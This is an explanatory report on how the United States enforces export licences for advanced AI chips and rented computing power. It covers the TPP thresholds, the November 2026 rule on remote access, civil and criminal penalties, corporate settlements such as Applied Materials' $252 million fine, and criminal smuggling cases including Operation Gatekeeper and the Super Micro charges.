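# Enforcing compute export licences against chip sellers and cloud providers

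## What a compute export licence covers and whom it binds

A compute export licence is the permission a firm needs from the United States government to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to certain countries and customers abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a firm may also need one to rent out large amounts of computing power from chips already overseas.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, grants the licences and writes the rules on who needs one. These rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS has stated that its chip rules are meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage. The duty to hold a licence falls on private chip designers, server makers, distributors and data centre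 operators. Many of these firms work in countries whose governments do not enforce American licences.

### Which chips and which customers

Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the EAR's control list, and computers built around them under entry 4A090. The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

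Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The factor of two accounts for these two steps. The bit length corrects for precision, since a chip performs more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,832. The chip runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

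Licence applicants calculate the aggregate TPP of a group of chips by adding up the TPP of each chip, according to the August 2026 text of the regulations on CustomsMobile. A server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 126,700. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power applies above an aggregate TPP of 12 million, which is roughly 758 H100s or 95 such servers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure from TechCrunch of about 750 chips.

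Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the customer. Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, has 22 members by TechCrunch's count, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China, but Macau is not on the list, so the chip rules name it separately. BIS applies a "presumption of denial" to most advanced chips bound for these places, which means an applicant should expect a refusal.

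Since November 2023, a seller has needed a licence for any buyer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the buyer itself is located (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as a Chinese customer under this rule. BIS also keeps an Entity List of specific foreign companies, institutions and individuals to whom nobody may send controlled items without a licence, wherever those parties are.

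### How American jurisdiction follows a chip

An item made in the United States stays subject to the EAR after it leaves the country. If a Singaporean distributor resells an American-built server to a Malaysian firm years later, the resale still falls under American rules, even though no American takes part.

Most advanced AI chips come out of foundries in Asia, however, so US origin alone would miss them. The foreign direct product rule fills that gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* gives two ways in which a foreign-made chip can come under the EAR:

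- The chip is the "direct product" of certain technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR. A direct product, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024), is the immediate product of using that technology or software.
- The chip comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of certain US technology or software, or that has a major component which is. A major component is any equipment essential to production, and testing equipment counts.

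Leading foundries depend on American design software and machines, so in practice the second route covers almost any advanced AI chip. The November 2024 text covered chips only if they were bound for listed countries or for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, but the scope has since become worldwide. BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026 while repealing most of the rule around it, a decision that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) treats as a major development.

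A chip that is subject to the EAR does not always need an export licence. Whether it does depends on what the chip is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

### One server, from designer to tenant

Three acts can require a licence: an export, which sends an item out of the United States; a reexport, which sends it from one foreign country to another; and an in-country transfer, which changes its user or use within one foreign country. Suppose a server with eight H100s ends up in a Malaysian data centre, and the company renting it has a Chinese parent.

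Nvidia designs the chip in California and a foundry in Taiwan makes it. Delivering the finished chips to a server maker in Taiwan is an in-country transfer, which normally needs no licence because Taiwan is not among the destinations for which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires one. The foundry has to be more careful with designers it knows less well. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and for the firms that package and test chips. According to Morrison Foerster, these companies must presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data centre chips, unless the designer has approved or authorised status or the companies can overcome the presumption in one of a few permitted ways.

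The server maker installs the chips and sells the server to a distributor in Singapore. That shipment is a reexport, and the server maker must apply for the licence. If the server shipped from a factory in Texas, the sale would be an export with the same licence requirement. Until November 2026, an ordinary sale to a Singaporean buyer needed no licence in practice. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS has now added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the covered destinations because of the risk of diversion, meaning delivery to a user or country other than the declared one. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

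When the distributor resells the server to the Malaysian operator, it is reexporting the server and needs its own authorisation. A sale to another firm in Singapore would be an in-country transfer and would also need authorisation. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export that passes through other countries counts as an export to its final destination. If an American seller ships a server to Singapore and it will then go on to Shanghai, the seller has exported it to China.

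The operator can need a licence even when no hardware moves. It may have bought the server lawfully for local customers and later decided to rent capacity to the Chinese-owned company. If the computing power it supplies to such companies passes 12 million TPP, the change of use now requires a licence. One eight-chip server is far below that threshold, but the count covers the whole data centre and any others linked to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) places the duty on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer".

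That wording leaves some room for argument, because one firm may own a data centre, another may own the servers in it, and a third may control who logs in. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes BIS reworking an earlier authorisation scheme with this kind of split in mind. Which of the three firms "makes the transfer" when a new tenant arrives may depend on the contracts between them.

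A cloud tenant receives only the results of its computations, not the chips. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this view in 2014 (Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). It reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). According to WilmerHale, the new obligations fall on companies that supply the hardware and companies that possess it afterwards. A tenant does neither, so it has no licence to apply for, although its ownership determines whether others need one.

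### What a seller must know

Some of these requirements apply whatever the seller believes. A server going to a Malaysian-owned operator needs a licence even if everyone in the transaction is honest. Under the control on rented computing power, however, a supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" that the chips will serve the restricted use.

The EAR's knowledge standard is stricter than the ordinary meaning of the word suggests. The definition that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2004) quoted in a proposal to revise it covers both positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will arise. The authorities may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. A sales manager who asks no questions because he suspects that a buyer is a front can therefore have knowledge in the legal sense.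 Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) confirms that the November 2026 rule uses the same high-probability standard.

The standard applies to sellers mostly through red flags, which are signs of possible diversion that a seller must resolve before going ahead. BIS has now made one of them explicit. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier must ask what checks a foreign data centre runs on its customers, and that it is a red flag if the data centre cannot or will not give enough information. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) states the consequence more bluntly, saying that a supplier that meets such a refusal "is presumed to know" of a prohibited use.

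### How the controls have changed since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022, together with controls on chipmaking equipment and supercomputers. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later, and Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) summarises the changes. Sellers could work around a limit on the power of a single chip by supplying more, smaller chips for buyers to combine, so BIS added a second threshold, for performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries beyond China, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, though with a presumption of approval for most customers outside D:5 and Macau. The same revision introduced the headquarters test.

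In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and limits on the total computing power many other countries could receive. Under an exception for small orders, a buyer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did, but it left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months. Exporters were unsure which older duties had survived, and BIS had to issue guidance confirming that the headquarters test still applied.

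On 15 January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial for some chip exports to China with case-by-case review. Sellers still need a licence in every case, but they are more likely to get one. The change applies to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, including Nvidia's H200. Under the notice in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive of that product, an independent American laboratory must test samples, and the applicant must list remote users with ties to China or any of seven other places. The change covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Reexports and sales to Chinese-owned firms elsewhere still face a presumption of denial.

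The November 2026 rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and brought rented computing power under licensing. It is an interim final rule that is already in force, but details may change because BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for what earlier documents called "artificial intelligence" or "AI", though the chips it refers to are the same. A footnote attributes the new wording to Executive Order 14434.

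### Why the duty falls on firms

BIS has only the powers that Congress gave it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorises it to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, and to prohibit those that lack authorisation. The person or company that exports, reexports or transfers an item is responsible for complying, and can be penalised under the same statute for failing to do so.

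A foreign government has no duty to enforce an American export licence merely because the server is on its territory. The Export Administration Regulations are American domestic law, and they do not oblige Malaysia to inspect a warehouse or prosecute a distributor for breaking them. They can restrict what others may sell to a government, as they do with Iran's, but that does not oblige the government to enforce them. Washington can, however, change the terms on which a country gets chips. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions and new licence requirements.

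When controlled computing power reaches a barred user, American law starts with the private parties in the supply chain. The wider debate over who should be held responsible covers four candidates: the smuggler who lied about the destination, the seller who supplied the hardware, the cloud provider who rented it out, and the host state where the buyer, reseller or data centre operates.

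## The sanctions behind a licence and how companies have been fined

A firm that exports, reexports or transfers controlled chips without the licence it needs violates the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). So does a firm that helps someone else do so, makes a false statement to BIS or fails to keep the records the EAR require. BIS can punish violations itself, with fines and orders that cut a firm off from American goods. It can also refer a case to the Department of Justice, which decides whether to prosecute. The November 2026 controls on rented computing power are part of the EAR, so violations of them carry the same sanctions.

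| Sanction | Who imposes it | What the government must show | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | BIS | A violation, usually without any need to show fault | Five years from the violation |
| Prison or criminal fine | A federal court | A wilful violation | Five years from the offence to the indictment |
| Denial order as a penalty | BIS | A violation | Five years from the violation |
| Denial order after a conviction | BIS | A conviction for an export offence or certain related crimes | The order must end within ten years of the conviction |
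| Temporary denial order | BIS | A likely future violation | 180 days at a time, renewable |
| Revocation of a licence | BIS | A violation, if revocation is a penalty; BIS can also revoke licences as a precaution | Five years if revocation is a penalty |
| Seizure | Commerce, customs or Justice officials | Grounds to believe that the goods are part of an illegal export | Only while the goods are within reach |
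| Civil forfeiture | The seizing agency or a court | A link between the goods and a violation | Generally five years from the discovery of the violation |
| Criminal forfeiture | A federal court | A conviction | The same as for the prosecution |

The five-year limits come from general federal law, because ECRA's penalty section does not set its own. In 2024 Congress extended the limit for violations of economic sanctions to ten years but left the export-control limit at five. Each unlicensed shipment is a separate violation with its own five-year period. Under *Part 766*, BIS's rules for enforcement proceedings, that period stops running when BIS files its charges with an administrative law judge. A company under investigation may get a lower fine by agreeing to extend the deadline.

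### Civil fines

The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, which is part of ECRA, sets the maximum civil fine for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount rises with inflation, and BIS's *Penalties* page puts it at $374,474 from January 2025. The current formula is therefore:

Maximum fine per violation = the greater of $374,474 and 2 × the value of the transaction

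Twice the transaction's value is the larger figure for any transaction above about $187,000. A single server with eight H100s can cost more than that, so the price of the hardware will usually determine the maximum fine for an illegal sale of AI chips.

BIS can usually hold a firm liable without proving that it knew it needed a licence, or even that it was careless. A distributor that ships a server from Singapore to Shanghai without a licence is liable even if it made an honest mistake, though BIS may then reduce the fine or send a warning letter instead.

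Some violations depend on what the firm knew. BIS's *Part 764* prohibits anyone from buying, storing, financing or servicing an item they know has been or is about to be exported illegally. The control on rented computing power also depends on knowledge, so BIS would have to prove that the supplier had that knowledge.

BIS begins a formal case by sending the firm a charging letter, which the firm has 30 days to answer. The firm can demand a hearing before an administrative law judge, where the rules of evidence used in ordinary courts do not apply. The judge recommends a decision, and the Under Secretary who heads BIS makes the final one.

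Firms have good reason to settle before this process starts, because BIS generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction if the firm settles early. If the talks fail, BIS can add charges for the same shipment, such as making false statements on the export declaration, and each charge can carry its own fine.

### Criminal penalties

A criminal conviction requires proof of wilfulness beyond reasonable doubt. BIS guidance describes wilful conduct as a decision to act "with the knowledge that such action would constitute a violation of U.S. law". This test is stricter than the EAR's knowledge standard, because prosecutors must also show that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal.

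Under ECRA, individuals face up to 20 years in prison, and both individuals and companies face fines of up to $1 million per violation. General federal sentencing law also allows a court to fine an offender up to twice its gain from the crime, which can be much more. BIS cannot bring or settle criminal cases, but it can impose a civil fine for the same conduct, and it may take any criminal penalty into account when it does.

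### Denial orders and the loss of licences

A denial order bars a person or company from taking part in any transaction in items subject to the EAR. BIS explains that anyone else who takes part in an export transaction with them also breaks the law. If BIS issued an order against a Malaysian data centre operator, Nvidia and every distributor of its chips would have to stop supplying the operator.

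BIS can impose a denial order as a penalty for a violation. It can also suspend the order, so the firm can keep trading unless it breaks the conditions of its settlement. These conditions often include paying the fine on time, auditing past sales or training staff.

BIS can also deny export privileges for up to ten years to anyone convicted of an export offence or of certain related crimes, such as smuggling, conspiracy or making false statements. It does not have to prove the violation again. BIS issued 29 of these denial orders in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

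BIS can act fastest with a temporary denial order, which it can issue without warning the firm or hearing its side. BIS must show that the order is necessary to prevent an "imminent" violation. Under its rules, a violation can be imminent because it is likely, even if its timing is unknown, so evidence that a firm's past violations were deliberate and covert can be enough. The order lasts up to 180 days and BIS can renew it repeatedly, for up to a year at a time if the violations form a pattern. The firm can appeal, but the order remains in force during the appeal.

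BIS can also revoke a firm's licences as a penalty for a violation, and its rules allow it to revise, suspend or revoke any licence as a protective measure. This power affects more of the chip trade now that the November 2026 rule has widened the licence requirements.

### Seizure and forfeiture

Seizure means taking custody of goods, while forfeiture transfers their ownership to the government. ECRA authorises the Secretary of Commerce to inspect, detain and seize items subject to its controls. The U.S. Code's older *Illegal exportation of war materials* section, which dates from 1917, allows goods to be seized if someone is exporting them illegally or intends to. Under it, the Treasury and officials whom the President authorises can also seize goods that have already been exported. President Eisenhower authorised the Attorney General to use this wider power in 1960.

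The government can use the civil forfeiture procedure in the U.S. Code to keep seized goods without convicting anyone. If it wins a conviction, the offender must give up the goods, property used in the crime and the gross proceeds. Gross proceeds include all the revenue, so a smuggler who bought servers for $10 million and resold them for $12 million could lose $12 million rather than the $2 million profit.

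These powers work best before the chips leave the United States. At an American port, officers can open a crate, check its contents against the export declaration and hold it while they investigate the buyer. In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS recorded 705 detentions and 232 seizures across all controlled products.

Once a shipment lands abroad, American officers have no police powers over it. ECRA permits investigations outside the United States only where they are "consistent with applicable law", so in practice BIS depends on the host state. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes how BIS agents went with Singaporean authorities to inspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected chip diversion. Local officers can seize servers if the smuggler has also broken local law, for example by lying on a customs form, but they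 may have no grounds if the only offence is the lack of an American licence.

If the chips reach a data centre in China, the US government has no realistic prospect of recovering them. The money from the sale is sometimes easier to recover, because payments may pass through American banks or be used to buy American property. Customs law pauses the five-year limit on forfeiture suits while the property to be forfeited is outside the United States, but this only helps if that property comes back.

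### Reaching a foreign firm with no American assets

Suppose a Malaysian reseller with no office, bank account or property in the United States sends servers to China. BIS can deliver a charging letter by courier. If the reseller ignores it, the administrative law judge must accept BIS's factual allegations as true and recommend a penalty. BIS can therefore impose a fine but may never collect it, because courts in most countries do not enforce another state's penalties.

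The Department of Justice can also indict the reseller's managers. It must indict them within five years, but they can be arrested much later if they travel to the United States or to a country that agrees to extradite them. The prosecution has little direct effect on managers who stay at home.

A denial order works even if the reseller has no American assets, because the reseller's suppliers would break American law by selling it controlled items. BIS can also place the reseller on the Entity List without having to prove a violation.

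The effect of either measure depends on the firm. A data centre operator needs replacement parts, technical support and newer chips, so losing access to American suppliers could ruin its business. A shell company that exists for one shipment has much less to lose, and its owners can register another. BIS can extend a denial order to related companies and people to prevent this, but it has to identify them first.

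Foreign firms that still need American products do pay their fines. In January 2026 BIS fined Exyte, a German company, $1.5 million and made payment a condition of any export licence Exyte held or might seek (The Volkov Law Group, *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers*).

### How the Applied Materials fine was calculated

Applied Materials, a Californian company, makes machines for chip factories. In September 2020 BIS told the company by letter that it needed a licence to sell certain items to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chip foundry. Three months later, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List.

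Applied worried that waiting for a licence could put $1 billion a year of business at risk, according to Kharon, a risk intelligence company. Applied began doing only part of the work in the United States to build its ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. Its Korean subsidiary then finished the machines and shipped them to China. Applied believed this work "substantially transformed" them into Korean products outside American export controls. Customs officials use that test to decide which tariffs apply, but it is not part of the EAR, and BIS treated the machines as American throughout.

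Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) counts 56 reexports or attempted reexports between November 2020 and July 2022, worth about $126 million in total. The two parts of the formula give very different results:

- Fixed amount: 56 × $374,474 = about $21 million
- Twice the value: 2 × $126 million = about $252 million

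Applied agreed to pay the larger sum in February 2026. BIS (2026) described it as the maximum the statute allows and the second-highest penalty in its history. By then the earliest reexports were more than five years old, so Applied had probably agreed to extend the deadline.

BIS does not seek the maximum in every case. Its settlement guidelines set a starting range that depends on whether the company reported the violation itself and whether the case is "egregious". BIS decides the second point mainly by looking at wilfulness or recklessness, what managers knew and the harm to national security. For Applied's $126 million of sales, the ranges would have been:

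| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Company reported the violation | Up to half the transaction value: $63 million | Up to half the maximum fine: $126 million |
| Company did not report it | Up to the full transaction value: $126 million | Up to the maximum fine: $252 million |

BIS can then adjust the figure for factors such as cooperation, past violations and the quality of the company's compliance programme. Applied's fine is what the guidelines would produce, with no reduction, for an egregious case that the company did not report. Fisher-Owens, an export control lawyer, similarly told Kharon that BIS would seek high penalties where "there's no real mitigation". He also thought that BIS believed large companies would ignore small fines.

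The settlement includes a denial order, which BIS suspended for three years. If Applied misses a payment or breaks the other terms, BIS can activate the order and stop Applied from exporting its own machines. Applied must also complete two audits of its compliance programme and certify the results to BIS. The employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments have left the company. The Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without taking action.

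### Other corporate settlements

Cadence Design Systems, which sells software and hardware for designing chips, agreed in July 2025 to pay BIS $95 million for supplying these tools to Chinese organisations on the Entity List. It also pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case. The total came to just over $140 million, less than the sum of the penalties, because BIS and the Justice Department each gave Cadence credit for some of what it paid the other.

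Exyte's case involved much more ordinary goods. Its Chinese subsidiary arranged for local distributors to deliver 884 items, including flowmeters and pressure transmitters, to an SMIC factory in Beijing. The deliveries did not cross a border, and all the items were "EAR99", the least restricted category of goods subject to the EAR. They still needed a licence because SMIC was on the Entity List. The Volkov Law Group notes that the subsidiary knew who the customer was but did not realise that the rules covered sales within China. Exyte reported the violations itself and paid a fine of slightly more than half the value of the goods.

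Coastal PVA Technology, a small Californian firm, sold SMIC $400,088 worth of brushes for cleaning silicon wafers. It told BIS that it had not known it needed a licence. BIS fined Coastal $1.7 million but suspended the fine for a year because the firm had limited ability to pay (Arnold & Porter, *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology*, 2026). Coastal must train its compliance staff, audit its exports and report any further violations it finds.

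Coastal's fine was more than four times the value of its sales. It could exceed the "twice the value" limit because the fixed amount applies to each violation separately. A company that makes many small illegal sales can therefore face a much larger fine, relative to its revenue, than one that makes a few large ones.

Bosch, another German company, agreed to pay a $36 million fine for $72 million of sales to the Chinese technology company Huawei (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*). The fine is half the value of the sales, which is the top of the starting range for a non-egregious case that the company itself reported. Bosch also cooperated with investigators and became the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Department of Justice policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*.

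| Company | Value of the sales | Fine | Fine as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |
| Bosch | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |
| Exyte | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% |
| Coastal | $0.4 million | $1.7 million, suspended | 425% |

A more recent settlement shows that a seller's duties can continue after delivery. In October 2026 Lambda Research, an American maker of optical design software, agreed to pay $2 million over 66 alleged violations. Some arose because Lambda kept making software updates available to a customer after BIS had added that customer to the Entity List (Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026)). AI chips also depend on regular software updates, so their sellers could face similar charges if they keep supporting a customer after BIS lists it.

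### No known fine for AI chips or cloud services

Most of these settlements involved chipmaking equipment, factory parts or design tools, and none concerned AI chips or rented computing power. BIS does not appear to have announced a fine against a seller of AI chips or a cloud provider. The government has instead relied on criminal cases, with 17 defendants facing charges in six semiconductor smuggling investigations by November 2026, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

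The settlements are still a reasonable guide to how BIS would calculate a fine for an illegal sale of AI chips, since the formula is the same. They are less helpful for rented computing power, because it is unclear how BIS would value the transaction. Under its guidelines, BIS generally values a lease of American items at the price of the lease. Suppose an operator illegally rents servers worth $30 million to a Chinese-owned company for $6 million. If BIS uses the value of the servers, the maximum fine is $60 million. If it treats the rental contract as a lease, the maximum is $12 million. BIS wrote the guidelines in 2024, before it had a specific control on rented computing power, and that control is too recent for any settlement to have settled the question.

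Companies are nonetheless preparing for enforcement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) advises firms across the chip and AI supply chain to prepare for possible inquiries under the November rule.

### BIS's penalty totals

BIS reported about $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. These totals combine civil penalties with the results of criminal cases:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
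|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | $10 million | $108 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $216 million |
| Total | $16 million | $324 million |

BIS calls this an 18-fold increase, although its rounded figures imply about 20-fold. Much of the rise in civil penalties came from a single case, since Cadence's $95 million penalty equalled almost nine-tenths of the 2025 figure. Measuring from 2024 also makes the increase look larger, because in 2023 BIS fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei. That fine is still BIS's largest stand-alone penalty.

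The totals cover every kind of export offence, many of them unrelated to computing. BIS's list of criminal convictions for the 2025 fiscal year includes people who smuggled firearms to Mexico, sent aircraft parts to Venezuela or falsified export papers for stolen vehicles. Most of the violations BIS acted on did not lead to a fine. That year it sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative enforcement actions.

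The civil total for 2026 will be much higher, because Applied's fine alone is more than twice the 2025 figure. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that pending legislation in Congress could raise the limits on fines, and that the government has slowed the training and outreach that help companies comply.

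## The case for prosecuting smugglers and relying on sellers' own checks

The US government has so far treated the illegal trade in AI chips as a problem of smugglers, bringing criminal cases instead of imposing fines, and Nvidia supports this approach. On this view, the person who lies about a server's destination is at fault, and the state should find and prosecute that person. Sellers should check their customers and help investigators, but not be held responsible for a lie told several sales later. Extra duties would mostly burden honest firms, since smugglers ignore the rules.

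Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had complied with all American export control laws and had never knowingly diverted its chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). But he also told the committee's chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

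Huang blamed the diversion on a supply chain too complicated to track, saying it happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia's chips go first to server makers, and the company may never deal with the distributors and data centre operators further down the chain.

After an arrest in October 2026, Nvidia also called smuggling "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically" and said that its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions (NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*). Its technical argument is that smuggled chips get no support or repairs, and a large data centre needs both.

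The company runs its own checks, visiting customers after delivery to confirm that the chips are still there. In late November 2026 it promised to hire three compliance and security officers who will report to Huang, and to require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies their chips' location and identity (The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026)).

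American law partly supports this division of blame. When ordinary sales to Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence, a server maker that shipped there in good faith faced little legal risk, and the reseller who sent the server on to China broke the law. But BIS could in theory still fine an honest exporter whose customer had deceived it.

Four sets of criminal charges made public between November 2025 and October 2026 give some idea of how well this approach works. Most of the details in them are allegations, and only two people and one small company have pleaded guilty.

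### Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen

In November 2025, agents arrested Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen in Florida, Alabama and California. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes an alleged conspiracy, starting in September 2023, to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

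Ho and Li owned Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never taken part in a property deal. The indictment describes it as a front. According to Fortune (2025), the group looked for buyers in China and then placed orders through Janford and another American company. Raymond allegedly supplied chips through his electronics business in Alabama. He also consulted for Corvex, a computing company. Corvex told Fortune that it had no part in the scheme and had withdrawn a job offer to him.

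Two shipments totalling 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, one containing ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other containing 50 H200s. The A100 is an older chip with a TPP of 4,992, so the 400 that got through had about as much computing power as 126 H100s. If each supercomputer held eight H100s, which is a common design, the shipments that were stopped had roughly the same computing power as those that got through.

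The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. All four defendants face charges of conspiracy, violating ECRA, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. The government is seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s.

### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025, prosecutors in Houston announced a group of linked cases called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty on 10 October to smuggling and unlawful export, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI diversion case (KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025)).

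Hao Global had been inactive for a decade when Hsu began buying chips in October 2024. It operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address, according to court documents cited in Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the United States without the proper licence. In November he travelled to North Carolina to inspect his first order, worth $10.8 million. He then listed the goods on the shipping papers as "Computer Servers" and they were sent to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

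The $160 million figure covers chips that Hsu exported or tried to export. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of them reached China, and Ganjei said that investigators kept roughly $100 million more from leaving. Covering Katy News reports that the whole $160 million was stopped, which contradicts its own figure for what got through. Hsu had paid his supplier $53 million, so he may have exported most of what he paid for.

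Prosecutors charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, over dealings with a Hong Kong logistics company. Gong's alleged accomplices used "straw purchasers", people who buy goods for a hidden customer, and claimed the chips were for users in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched them do this in New Jersey on 12 May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment there the next day.

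Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. He allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After officers detained some of the goods, he allegedly directed discussions about a cover story to get them released.

The government seized more than $50 million of chips across the whole operation. Hsu faces up to ten years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. If convicted, Gong faces up to ten years and Yuan up to 20.

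### The Super Micro case

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom they describe as a "fixer". Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirmed the men's links to the company and said the company was not a defendant.

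The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged method. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as though for its own use. False records helped the orders pass Super Micro's internal approval. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through its Taiwan facilities to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

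Tom's Hardware reports in *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* that the buyer is a Thai company and that the servers went to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Alibaba denies receiving them.

The defendants allegedly set out thousands of "dummy" servers, or non-working replicas, to hide the gap in the warehouse. Some were there for a Super Micro audit in August 2025, and some were set out again for a later Commerce Department inspection. A surveillance camera filmed Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers so that they could move them.

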